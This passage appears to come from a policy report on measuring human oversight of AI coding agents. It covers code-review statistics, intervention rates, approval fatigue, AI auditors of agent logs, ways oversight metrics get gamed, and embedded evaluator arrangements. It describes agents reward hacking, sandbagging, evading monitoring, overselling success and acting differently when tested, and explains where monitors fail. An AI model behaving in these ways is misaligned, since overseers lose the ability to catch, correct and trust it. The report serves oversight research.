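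Finally, a sector has one controller, or a small team with fixed roles, whereas several researchers may direct agents whose work ends up in the same training run. Suppose five researchers each understand 80% of a system. Together they may understand all of it if their gaps are in different places, but if all five skipped the same fifth, nobody understands that part. The average score is 80% in both cases, so individual awareness scores are a poor way to judge the team. A comprehension audit of the whole team would show the difference, and a seeded-error test could too, if it counted the faults that everyone missed.

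### Awareness questions for a day of experiments

Trying to write the questions shows how badly SAGAT fits. Bodkin and colleagues' proposal includes a fictional five-person team that can serve as an example. The team's software tries many settings for fine-tuning a model (training an existing model further). It gives each run a combined score for accuracy, regression tests and safety, and automatically sends the best model to a queue that other teams use. Coding agents wrote about 70% of the software.

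Suppose an evaluator freezes the team lead's screen at three in the afternoon, with forty runs under way.

| Level of awareness | Question for a controller | Question for the team lead | Source of the lead's right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | Which aircraft are climbing? | Which runs have stopped early? | The log |
| Understanding | Which aircraft has left its cleared route? | Why is run 14 ahead? | Perhaps nobody knows yet |
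| Anticipation | Which two will soon be too close? | Will run 14 still be ahead if someone repeats it? | A repeat, which may take days |

The evaluator can easily score the question about stopped runs, but it matters little whether the lead remembers the answer, because the lead can look it up when needed. SPAM would allow the lead to look it up and would measure how long the answer took. But a delay of ten seconds can be critical for a controller, whereas an hour's delay may not matter for the lead if no decision is due.

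The question about run 14 matters much more. Run 14 may have better settings, or its score may be wrong. In the scenario that Bodkin and colleagues describe, the lead believes that the ranking excludes runs that stop early, but the software fills in their missing results with the median of the completed runs. A run that crashed could therefore rank first. A SAGAT question about this would have exposed the lead's mistake, but only someone who already knew about the flaw could have written it. The auditor discovers the flaw by asking a follow-up question and then asking to see the code, which a fixed list of questions does not allow.

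Random timing is also wrong for this job, because a controller needs to know the situation all the time, whereas the lead mainly needs to know it before approving something. An evaluator could ask the lead at that point what has changed, which runs failed and what result would have made them say no. The evaluator could check some of the answers against the log, and an expert would have to judge the rest. This would be a sensible test, but closer to a short comprehension audit than to SAGAT.

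### Code review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues also collected field data from 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI in public, with between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Traces of coding agents, such as a "Generated with Claude Code" label, appeared on 17% of proposed changes by the last quarter. The true share is higher, because many tools leave no trace.

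Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted rose by 183%, from about 6,300 lines a quarter to 17,700. Among those with traces of AI use, it rose by 202%. The table compares single months and excludes accounts that submit very large numbers of changes. The last two rows are calculated from the study's monthly totals.

| | March 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, traces of AI |
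| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes that another person reviewed | 78% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 371 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

People still reviewed most changes, but they made less than half as many comments per line. Much of that drop came from the size of the changes, since the average change grew by more than 60% while comments per change fell by only about a quarter. A threshold would therefore be tracking a steep decline if it used comments per line, a moderate decline if it used comments per change, and almost no decline if it used the share of changes reviewed. A cap on changes per reviewer would also have become looser, because the same number of changes would contain more lines.

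Changes with traces of AI were typically 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review. Weighting projects by their number of core contributors instead of their number of changes removes the gap, so a few busy projects probably account for it.

The most worrying figures concern what Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators, 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in some quarter. Their share of accepted changes grew from 4.7% to 15.2%, while the share of their changes that another person reviewed fell from about half to 20%. But in projects that were active throughout, other people still reviewed 44% of fleet operators' changes in June 2026, so much of the drop comes from projects that joined the sample later. Bodkin and colleagues identified these accounts by volume alone, so some may run ordinary scripts rather than AI agents.

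Fewer comments don't necessarily mean that reviewers understand less. An AI reviewer may have removed the small errors that people used to point out, and the study doesn't count AI reviews. Reviewers may also ask an agent to explain the code, or talk to its author in a call that leaves no record. The line count includes machine-generated files, which few people would comment on. Conversely, the fictional team had normal-looking records, with every change reviewed at normal speed, but its lead still misunderstood how the ranking worked.

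Comments are still useful as a warning. Bodkin and colleagues cite research from 2014, long before coding agents, in which participation in code review predicted how many defects appeared after release. But they caution that such proxy measures have no clear level below which understanding has degraded. They also propose checking them against comprehension audits, which would directly test the proxies' validity.

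### What a falling intervention rate means

Anthropic's autonomy study includes a similarly ambiguous figure. Among the company's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. If people intervene only when they notice a mistake, then:

interventions = mistakes × share of mistakes noticed

Either term could have caused the fall, as this invented example shows.

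| | Mistakes per session | Share noticed | Interventions | Mistakes missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August | 6 | 90% | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| December, with a better agent | 3.7 | 90% | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| December, with weaker oversight | 6 | 55% | 3.3 | 2.7 |

Over the same period, the success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, which favours the explanation that the agent got better. However, Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded, and a session with an unnoticed mistake can look like a success. Planting a known number of mistakes would separate the two explanations by directly measuring the share that people notice.

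People also intervene for other reasons. In 32% of the interruptions that Anthropic classified, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A faster agent would reduce the second kind even if oversight didn't change.

New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each step to monitoring the work as a whole. That is plausible, and if so, a rule that counts approvals would penalise a reasonable way of working. The Decoder is more sceptical, stressing that experienced users grant much more freedom without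 intervening much more often. Anthropic also offers other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and the product's default settings push newcomers towards approving each step. Someone who has just approved a step also has little reason to interrupt it.

Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Some of the drop is unavoidable, since nobody can approve thousands of steps one by one, but it left people least involved in the work that is hardest to check afterwards.

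Anthropic argues that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor agents and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. The company has a commercial interest in this view, since it sells agents that are more useful when people interrupt them less, but the argument is sound. Regulators who accept it still need a measure of oversight capacity, and neither approvals nor interruptions provide one.

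### Approval fatigue and the design of agents

Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, so approving its requests can easily become a habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Some users avoid this by turning off all permission prompts, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

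Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this is mainly a failure of design. A controller's only job is to watch the traffic, but someone using an agent has to oversee it while doing their own work. The agent produces plans, reasoning, tool calls and messages to other agents faster than anyone can read them, and spreads them across components that may change or disappear. Even a simple question, such as why the agent switched tools, can be impossible to answer. People therefore take shortcuts. In one study cited in the paper, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

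They also warn that, because companies commonly train models on human feedback, careless approvals could teach the next model that poor work is acceptable. Their remedies include training people to recognise fatigue, rotating them between roles, and designing interfaces that slow them down at important moments and help them catch up on what the agent has done.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi wrote a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from chatbots and older kinds of automation. But if design matters as much as they think, a catch rate or workload score applies only to a person using a particular interface. A company that redesigned its approval screen would have to measure again, even if the staff and the agents stayed the same.

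The approval rate is a poor guide to fatigue. Users approve 97% of the permission requests in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. They could be declining exactly the 3% that are harmful, or they could be approving requests at random. An evaluator could tell these apart by inserting harmful requests and counting how many of them users decline.

Anthropic compared manual approval with an automatic mode and found that the automatic mode did at least as well on every measure it tested. It then made that mode the default for most of its plans. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the results seriously challenge any threshold that counts human approvals, because those approvals may add little safety.

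Neither Bodkin and colleagues' review study nor Anthropic's autonomy study included workload ratings or awareness questions, so neither can show how well those measures work for people supervising AI agents. A useful experiment would give the same developers two versions of an agent, one that asks for approval often and one that asks rarely, and plant mistakes in both. If workload ratings rose before developers started catching fewer of the mistakes, the ratings could give regulators an early warning.

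### AI auditors and their false alarms

Oversight capacity includes tools as well as people, so AI that reads agents' logs could greatly increase it. Testing how well this AI works requires logs in which people have already identified the bad behaviour. METR (2025) built a collection of such logs, called MALT, because it was using AI to monitor its own tests and had no reliable answers to check the AI's judgements against. The logs include examples of *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and *sandbagging*, in which it hides what it can do.

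Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, had five models audit the MALT logs. When set to raise false alarms on 5% of harmless logs, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. However, most of the sandbagging was artificial. Researchers had typically told a model to sabotage its task, then removed the instruction from its recorded reasoning. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a November news article that appears to cover the same study, gives a 98% catch rate for reward hacking and 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

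Someone has to check those 5,000 alarms. At an assumed 15 minutes each, which is probably low, this would take 1,250 hours, or 31 weeks for one full-time reviewer. False alarms account for 750 of those hours.

The ratio depends heavily on how common misbehaviour is. In a study for the AI research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) looked for misbehaviour in 8,600 real coding sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that in a public collection, agents seriously evaded monitoring in 1.9% of sessions and seriously oversold their success in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The next table applies a 98% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate to 100,000 sessions, again with 15 minutes per check. The last column is based on the assumption that people read sessions at random and recognise every case they see.

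| Sessions with misbehaviour | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Human time per real case | Time without the auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9,800 | 4,500 | 69% | 22 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 2% | 1,960 | 4,900 | 29% | 53 minutes | 12.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 98 | 4,995 | 2% | 13 hours | 250 hours |

At a rate of 2%, the auditor makes each hour of human time about 14 times as productive. But checking every flag would still take more than 1,700 hours, and the number of false alarms rises slightly as agents improve, because there are more harmless sessions to flag by mistake. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This improvement moves companies towards the bottom row, where 98% of flags are false and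 reviewers have good reason to expect a false alarm. The research on rare targets suggests that they would then miss more of the real cases.

At Anthropic, people see only about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that its software flags each week. At 15 minutes each, those 50 take about 12 hours. Checking all 100,000 would take 25,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for 625 people.

Fifteen minutes may also be far too short. After the Hugging Face incident, three outside investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and collected about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, as Semafor reported. Even working around the clock, they would have had less than seven minutes per transcript. They relied on AI for the analysis, which METR (2026) estimates used about $400,000 of computing credits. METR warned that the AI may have made errors nobody caught,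 and that one model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

Hall and Thompson conclude that current auditors are unsuitable where it is essential to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The estimate corrects the share of flagged sessions for the auditor's known error rates:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

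If the auditor has a 98% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, and it flags 6.9% of sessions, the true share is (0.069 − 0.05) ÷ (0.98 − 0.05), or about 2%. This calculation requires accurate error rates but no human review of individual flags. If the false alarm rate is 6% instead of 5%, the true share is about 1%.

Those error rates can change a lot with the evidence the auditor sees. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model judged 40 logs without records from the computer the agent ran on. It missed 65% of the reward hacking and raised false alarms on 62.5% of the legitimate runs, which is worse than random guessing. Honest failures are especially hard to judge because they can look much like cheating. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) therefore counts false alarms on honest failures separately, and finds that a more capable monitor is better at telling the two apart. Its main test still allowed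 false alarms on up to 20% of honest failures, so even a monitor that passed could raise many false alarms on difficult work, where agents often fail.

AI auditors may improve quickly. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested AI systems on finding errors in policy research, and the share they found rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months. The 99% applies to papers with one known error each, and a catch rate doesn't measure false alarms. Training can also increase false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) found that auditors rewarded for concerning findings learned to invent them. False alarms stayed rare when auditors instead competed in pairwise comparisons and some of the models they investigated were harmless.

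People also respond to false alarms by ignoring alarms. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) describes reviewers who sometimes dismissed automated warnings about a model's training tasks as false positives. Some of those warnings were correct, and the flawed tasks stayed in use. A test of the software alone would have counted those faults as caught. To find out whether AI review has raised a company's oversight capacity, an evaluator would have to plant faults and count how many the company corrects.

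## Whether the measures can be gamed

The number of planted faults that reviewers catch is most trustworthy as a measure when nobody at the company has a stake in the result. If a model's release depends on reviewers catching 80% of them, many people there will have a stake. Some of those people assign the reviews and know when the evaluators are present, so they could give the work to stronger reviewers during the test.

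In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Central banks had tried to steer economies using apparently stable relationships between money and spending, and those relationships broke down. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1976 that the more people base decisions on a social indicator, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Campbell's version is more worrying for oversight. Reviewers who must produce comments may spend their time writing them instead of reading the code, so the review gets worse while the number of comments rises.

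Both statements describe tendencies, and some measures remain informative even when people have a reason to game them. Airport screeners face retraining if they miss too many fictional threats, yet Buser and colleagues found that their scores for detecting these threats still predicted who would catch real items in covert tests. How easily people can game a measure therefore matters a great deal.

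Suppose a company must show that people review 80% of its code changes. It could send awkward changes through a system that the rule doesn't cover (*selection*), or count a glance at an AI-written summary as a review (*relabelling*). It could teach staff exactly what the inspectors look for (*coaching*), or record reviews that never happened (*fabrication*). Only fabrication is clearly fraud, so severe penalties for lying don't prevent the other three. Relabelling can happen in good faith. For example, Anthropic's figure for how much research Claude leads depends on how Claude graded the tasks.

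### Ratings, counts and hours

Self-rated workload is the easiest measure to game. The engineer in the earlier NASA-TLX example scored 66 after a morning of code review. Lowering the ratings for mental demand, time pressure and effort by 15 points each would bring the score down to 54, below a limit of 60. The engineer could do this alone and in no time, and nobody could prove the ratings false, because they describe a private impression. An engineer who wants to keep working may do it without being asked by a manager. An evaluator could look for a cluster of scores just under the limit, or compare named ratings with an anonymous survey of the same staff. Either check might show that a team's ratings were too low, but not which engineers had lowered theirs.

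Counts of reviews and comments take slightly more effort to game. The study of open-source projects by Bodkin and colleagues counted a change as reviewed if one person other than its author submitted a formal review, however brief. To bring AI-assisted changes back to the comment rate of March 2024, reviewers would have to write about three comments per change instead of one. They could add two remarks about variable names in a couple of minutes, and an AI model could write them even faster. The study counted at most 20 comments per reviewer on each change, which stops a few prolific commenters from distorting the average but wouldn't prevent reviewers from raising it by adding two comments each.

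An evaluator could detect padded comment counts by reading a random sample of comments and checking how many led to an important change. Bodkin and colleagues would use the counts only to help decide where to audit, which weakens the incentive to inflate them. A team with high counts might be audited less often, but it could still be selected for a random audit.

Other work is easy to log as oversight. A company that had to spend a fifth of its research time on review could count planning meetings as review, or let engineers leave a code change open on one screen while they did other work on a second. Monitoring software makes this harder, but employees can fake the activity it records. In 2024 the bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees over simulated keyboard activity.

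Limits on working hours show how widespread evasion can become. In 2003 the body that accredits US medical residencies limited trainee doctors to an average of 80 hours a week, with further limits on long shifts. Christopher Landrigan and colleagues surveyed first-year doctors confidentially over the following year, and reported in 2006 that 84% of the 1,278 in their analysis had broken the limits in at least one month. A trainee who officially reports a breach puts the programme's accreditation at risk, and would suffer personally if the programme lost it.

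Truck drivers in the United States long recorded their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. In a study published in 1992, Elisa Braver and colleagues interviewed more than a thousand drivers and classified almost three-quarters as violators of the hours rules. The government later required electronic devices that record when a truck is moving. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found in 2021 that violations of the hours rules then fell, but accidents did not. Inspectors also began citing drivers at small firms more often for unsafe driving such as speeding, probably because those drivers were trying to cover the same distance in less time. Code reviewers with a strict limit on their hours could likewise read faster to get through the same amount of code.

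A cap on agents per engineer has similar loopholes. One agent can start ten others, or an engineer can register half of their agents under a colleague's name. The cytology rule closes a gap like this by counting a screener's slides at every laboratory, but a cap on agents would also need a way to count those started by other agents.

### Warnings before a test

Seeded-error scores are harder to fake because the evaluator keeps the list of planted errors. Someone who wants to cheat has to find out where the errors are or when the test will happen.

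Airport screeners have been tipped off about covert tests of their work. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2006 that government officials and a private screening contractor at San Francisco International Airport had tracked undercover testers on surveillance cameras and given screeners their descriptions between August 2003 and May 2004. The investigation followed allegations by a former employee of the contractor. In April 2006, a Transportation Security Administration official also emailed security staff around the country about possible covert tests, including details of how the testers operated. At a 2007 House committee hearing about the message, the agency's head denied that anyone had meant to help screeners cheat.

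A tip-off can be cheap and very effective. If reviewers normally catch 60% of planted faults but learn about half of the faults in advance, their score becomes:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%

Reviewers who received a warning would pass an 80% threshold without getting any better at review. The main risk for whoever warns them is that someone will disclose the warning, and this risk grows with the number of people who receive it.

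An unexpectedly good result can also be a sign of gaming. In a 2003 exercise at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, guards defeated mock attackers in all four scenarios, although computer simulations had predicted that the guards would lose two. The Department of Energy's inspector general found that some of the guards had seen the simulations beforehand. Similarly, if a team of code reviewers catches 95% of planted faults but users keep finding serious bugs in code it approved, the planted faults may be too easy to spot, or someone may be leaking them to the team.

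A company also has legal ways to raise its score. It can assign its best reviewers to the weeks when tests are likely, but this fails if testing is continuous. It can train an AI tool to recognise the style of the evaluator's faults, much as screeners may come to recognise old threat images. This fails if evaluators keep changing how they write the faults. And because evaluators need the company's help to plant realistic faults, it can argue beforehand that the difficult ones are unfair, so evaluators must be able to overrule it.

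### Rehearsing for a comprehension audit

Tests of knowledge can tempt people to cheat. In 2014 the US Air Force discovered that officers who controlled nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to their monthly proficiency tests. It eventually implicated more than 90 of them. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders used perfect scores when deciding promotions, so even officers who could have passed honestly had a reason to cheat.

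A comprehension audit has no fixed answers to share, but engineers could cram for it or read out answers written by an AI system. To prevent this, Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, a ban on AI-generated answers, and a rule against punishing staff, which gives staff less reason to cheat. Auditors also check the written records, and they can depart from their agenda to follow up on an answer that sounds rehearsed or fail a team they suspect of cheating.

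Follow-up questions are probably the best of these defences, because someone who has memorised an explanation will usually struggle to apply it to a case it didn't cover. The written evidence is weaker, since teams that know auditors read decision records can have an agent write a thoughtful design note for every change.

The company also chooses who attends. Auditors can compare the list with the history of the work, require other contributors to attend and disregard anyone who had no real part in it. Since only one person has to be able to answer each important question, a company could assign an engineer to study every major contribution, though that would be expensive. It would hardly count as gaming if the engineer studied the work before the company approved it, because somebody would then understand the work in time to object.

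Relabelling is a more serious problem. The engineers in the earlier example could replace their filter's written rules with a trained model, whose behaviour nobody has to explain. Much of the filter would then be exempt, and they might find the audit easier while understanding the filter less. No auditor could call this cheating, and it would be visible only to someone who tracked how much of the development process had moved into the exempt category.

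A company could also keep work out of the audit. Bodkin and colleagues accept that covert projects can escape it, but argue that any important project will eventually need a lot of computing power, which companies track closely.

### Who keeps the secret and who pays for failure

Unannounced sampling works only if the sample stays secret. The accounting firm KPMG hired staff from the body that inspects auditors, and senior people at the firm obtained confidential lists of the audits that the body planned to examine. They then revised the files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges over this conduct. Karpf's warning about evaluators who hope to work for the company they evaluate therefore applies even to a regulator with legal powers.

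Bodkin and colleagues would rotate auditors between teams and exclude any who had helped to produce or supervise the work. A review board would look for auditors who rely too heavily on AI or apply different standards. It would also receive figures on the time between each audit request and the meeting, including the slowest 5% of cases. This is sensible because a team that keeps postponing the meeting gets more time to study.

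They also acknowledge conflicts of interest. Management may press internal auditors to clear a scheduled release, and outside auditors may depend on the company for income or access to data. Their strongest remedy is a compulsory external audit by someone the company did not choose, with certification and continuing supervision of the auditors. But they concede that few organisations can do the work, that there are few AI companies to audit, and that participation is mostly voluntary, so auditors may not be free to report a failure.

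Pairing measures can also make gaming easier to detect, provided that the trick that improves one doesn't improve the other. A reviewer who catches planted faults by rejecting everything will have a high false alarm rate. Skimming lowers workload and shortens the queue but should also lower the catch rate. Comment counts and logged hours are a poor pair, because a reviewer can raise both by leaving a code change open all afternoon and adding two trivial remarks.

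Protecting staff who fail makes honest answers more likely, but it can also make staff less careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Kathleen Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automation more carefully. Holding the team responsible as a group may preserve some of that care.

Penalising the organisation doesn't remove the temptation to cheat either. It may pass to managers, who have more to lose from a failed test and more power to influence it. At San Francisco, officials and the contractor warned the screeners, and trainee doctors hide long hours partly to protect their programmes. A rule could penalise tampering far more heavily than failure. If a failed test delays a release by two weeks and a discovered leak delays it by six months, a manager who expects to fail would gain from a leak only if the chance of getting caught is below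 about one in twelve. That figure assumes that the leak would guarantee a pass and that the manager cares only about the expected delay.

### What embedded evaluators could check in autumn 2026

Most of these safeguards require an outsider with access to the company. Anthropic and OpenAI began providing some access in autumn 2026, on quite different terms.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six staff received company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. They can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company can't veto publication of their risk analyses, according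 to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). This was a clear improvement on the terms of an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Those reviewers worked from the company's report alone, and Anthropic could have blocked their review, although it made no redactions.

METR had already begun a larger study in August of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free AI use for the study. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the evaluators examined internal data on performance,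 computing power and staffing, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, describe the important gaps, and disagree with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

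Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to provide the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A threshold based on a redacted figure would be just as hard to verify, since the public would learn only that somebody had seen the figure and found it acceptable.

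OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside groups. The terms for two of them show how much control the company kept.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team and length | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI's own tests of model alignment |
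| Redactions | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | Nothing learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Right to explain the limits | Yes | Yes |

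The details for Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

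In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

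By early December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. In *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Faisal (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI now took the full scope to be "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits could leave Apollo unable to say whether the models might act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. AI systems may also behave differently when tested, a possibility METR (2026) raised about Claude Opus 4.6.

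None of these arrangements was meant to test whether staff understand their work or catch errors in it, and OpenAI's terms for Apollo would make a comprehension audit nearly impossible. Auditors would have to involve the company before questioning anyone except approved employees, so it could influence who attends and prepare them. Almost all the evidence would come from conversations with employees, so OpenAI could keep a failing grade out of the published report by declining to confirm what they had said. The auditors could then report only that OpenAI had declined. A seeded-error test would be easier to run, but only if the evaluator could plant faults without asking permission each time.

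METR's position at Anthropic is better suited to either kind of test, although critics doubt its independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre shared with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at will. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no fee, but its work depends on access that Anthropic chooses to give. This dependence might make METR hesitate to publish some findings, though its public disagreement over the early-warning threshold counts in its favour.

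Even with better access, evaluators would need specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. An example of such a claim would be "Our reviewers caught 43 of the 50 faults you planted", which an evaluator who had kept the list of faults secret could check in an afternoon.

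## How precise a measure must be to carry a rule

An evaluator who finds that reviewers caught 43 of 50 planted faults still has to decide whether 43 is enough, and whether another 50 faults would give a similar result. In 2026 Anthropic had much the same problem with a threshold in its safety policy for the speed of AI research. That threshold doesn't concern human oversight, but it is the closest thing to a working example. Anthropic wrote it in advance and an outside evaluator examined the data, yet neither could say for certain whether the company had crossed it.

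### A threshold of twice the speed

The current version of Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy is effective from 8 July (Anthropic, 2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways the company can meet the policy's threshold for automated research. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which its newest released model does not seem close to doing. The other is to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the baseline pace, so that one year brings as much progress as two used to. This second way also requires that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

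In August, Anthropic said publicly that its leading indicators pointed to a less than twofold speed-up. It was less sure in the private version of the same report, which METR read. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in that version and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up factor of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration.

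METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed this early-warning threshold by 15 July, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". They disagreed mainly about how to describe a number that was almost exactly at the limit.

METR's second report put the speed-up as of October at about 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Lorica reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, published estimates rose from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 and then 1.9 within six weeks, and the last increase came from adding internal Anthropic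 models.

People who read the same report reached different conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

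On 2 November, Anthropic warned in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it published a document stating that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it settled the question by declaring the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

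### What the wording left open

Much of the confusion would have remained even with better data, because the policy does not specify how to treat an uncertain estimate. The table applies five possible wordings to METR's figures for October.

| Wording of the threshold | Crossed in October? |
| --- | --- |
| The best estimate is at least 2 | No (1.9) |
| The company cannot rule out 2 | Yes (the interval includes 2) |
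| The whole interval is above 2 | No (it starts at 1.5) |
| AI's contribution alone doubles the pace | No (about 1.7) |
| The company expects to reach 2 | Depends on its forecast |

The 1.7 comes from METR's tentative judgement that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase, since 80% of 0.9 is 0.72. Any of these wordings would have been defensible in advance, but choosing one after the event amounts to choosing the answer.

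If Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, the vague wording delayed its announcement by 118 days. At twice the old pace, progress that once took nearly eight months would fit in that time. The wording also kept outsiders from checking the decision. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models, among other evidence, from METR's report, and Zinner notes that the filing neither identifies those models nor gives the amount of acceleration the company expects from them.

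The word "expect" is still useful in a rule. Benchmarks are lagging indicators, so a rule triggered only by observed results will always be late. Anthropic admitted in its November filings that it had previously failed to identify an acceleration until afterwards. But a forecast can trigger a rule fairly only if the company records it beforehand, with a date and a probability, so that others can later compare it with what happened.

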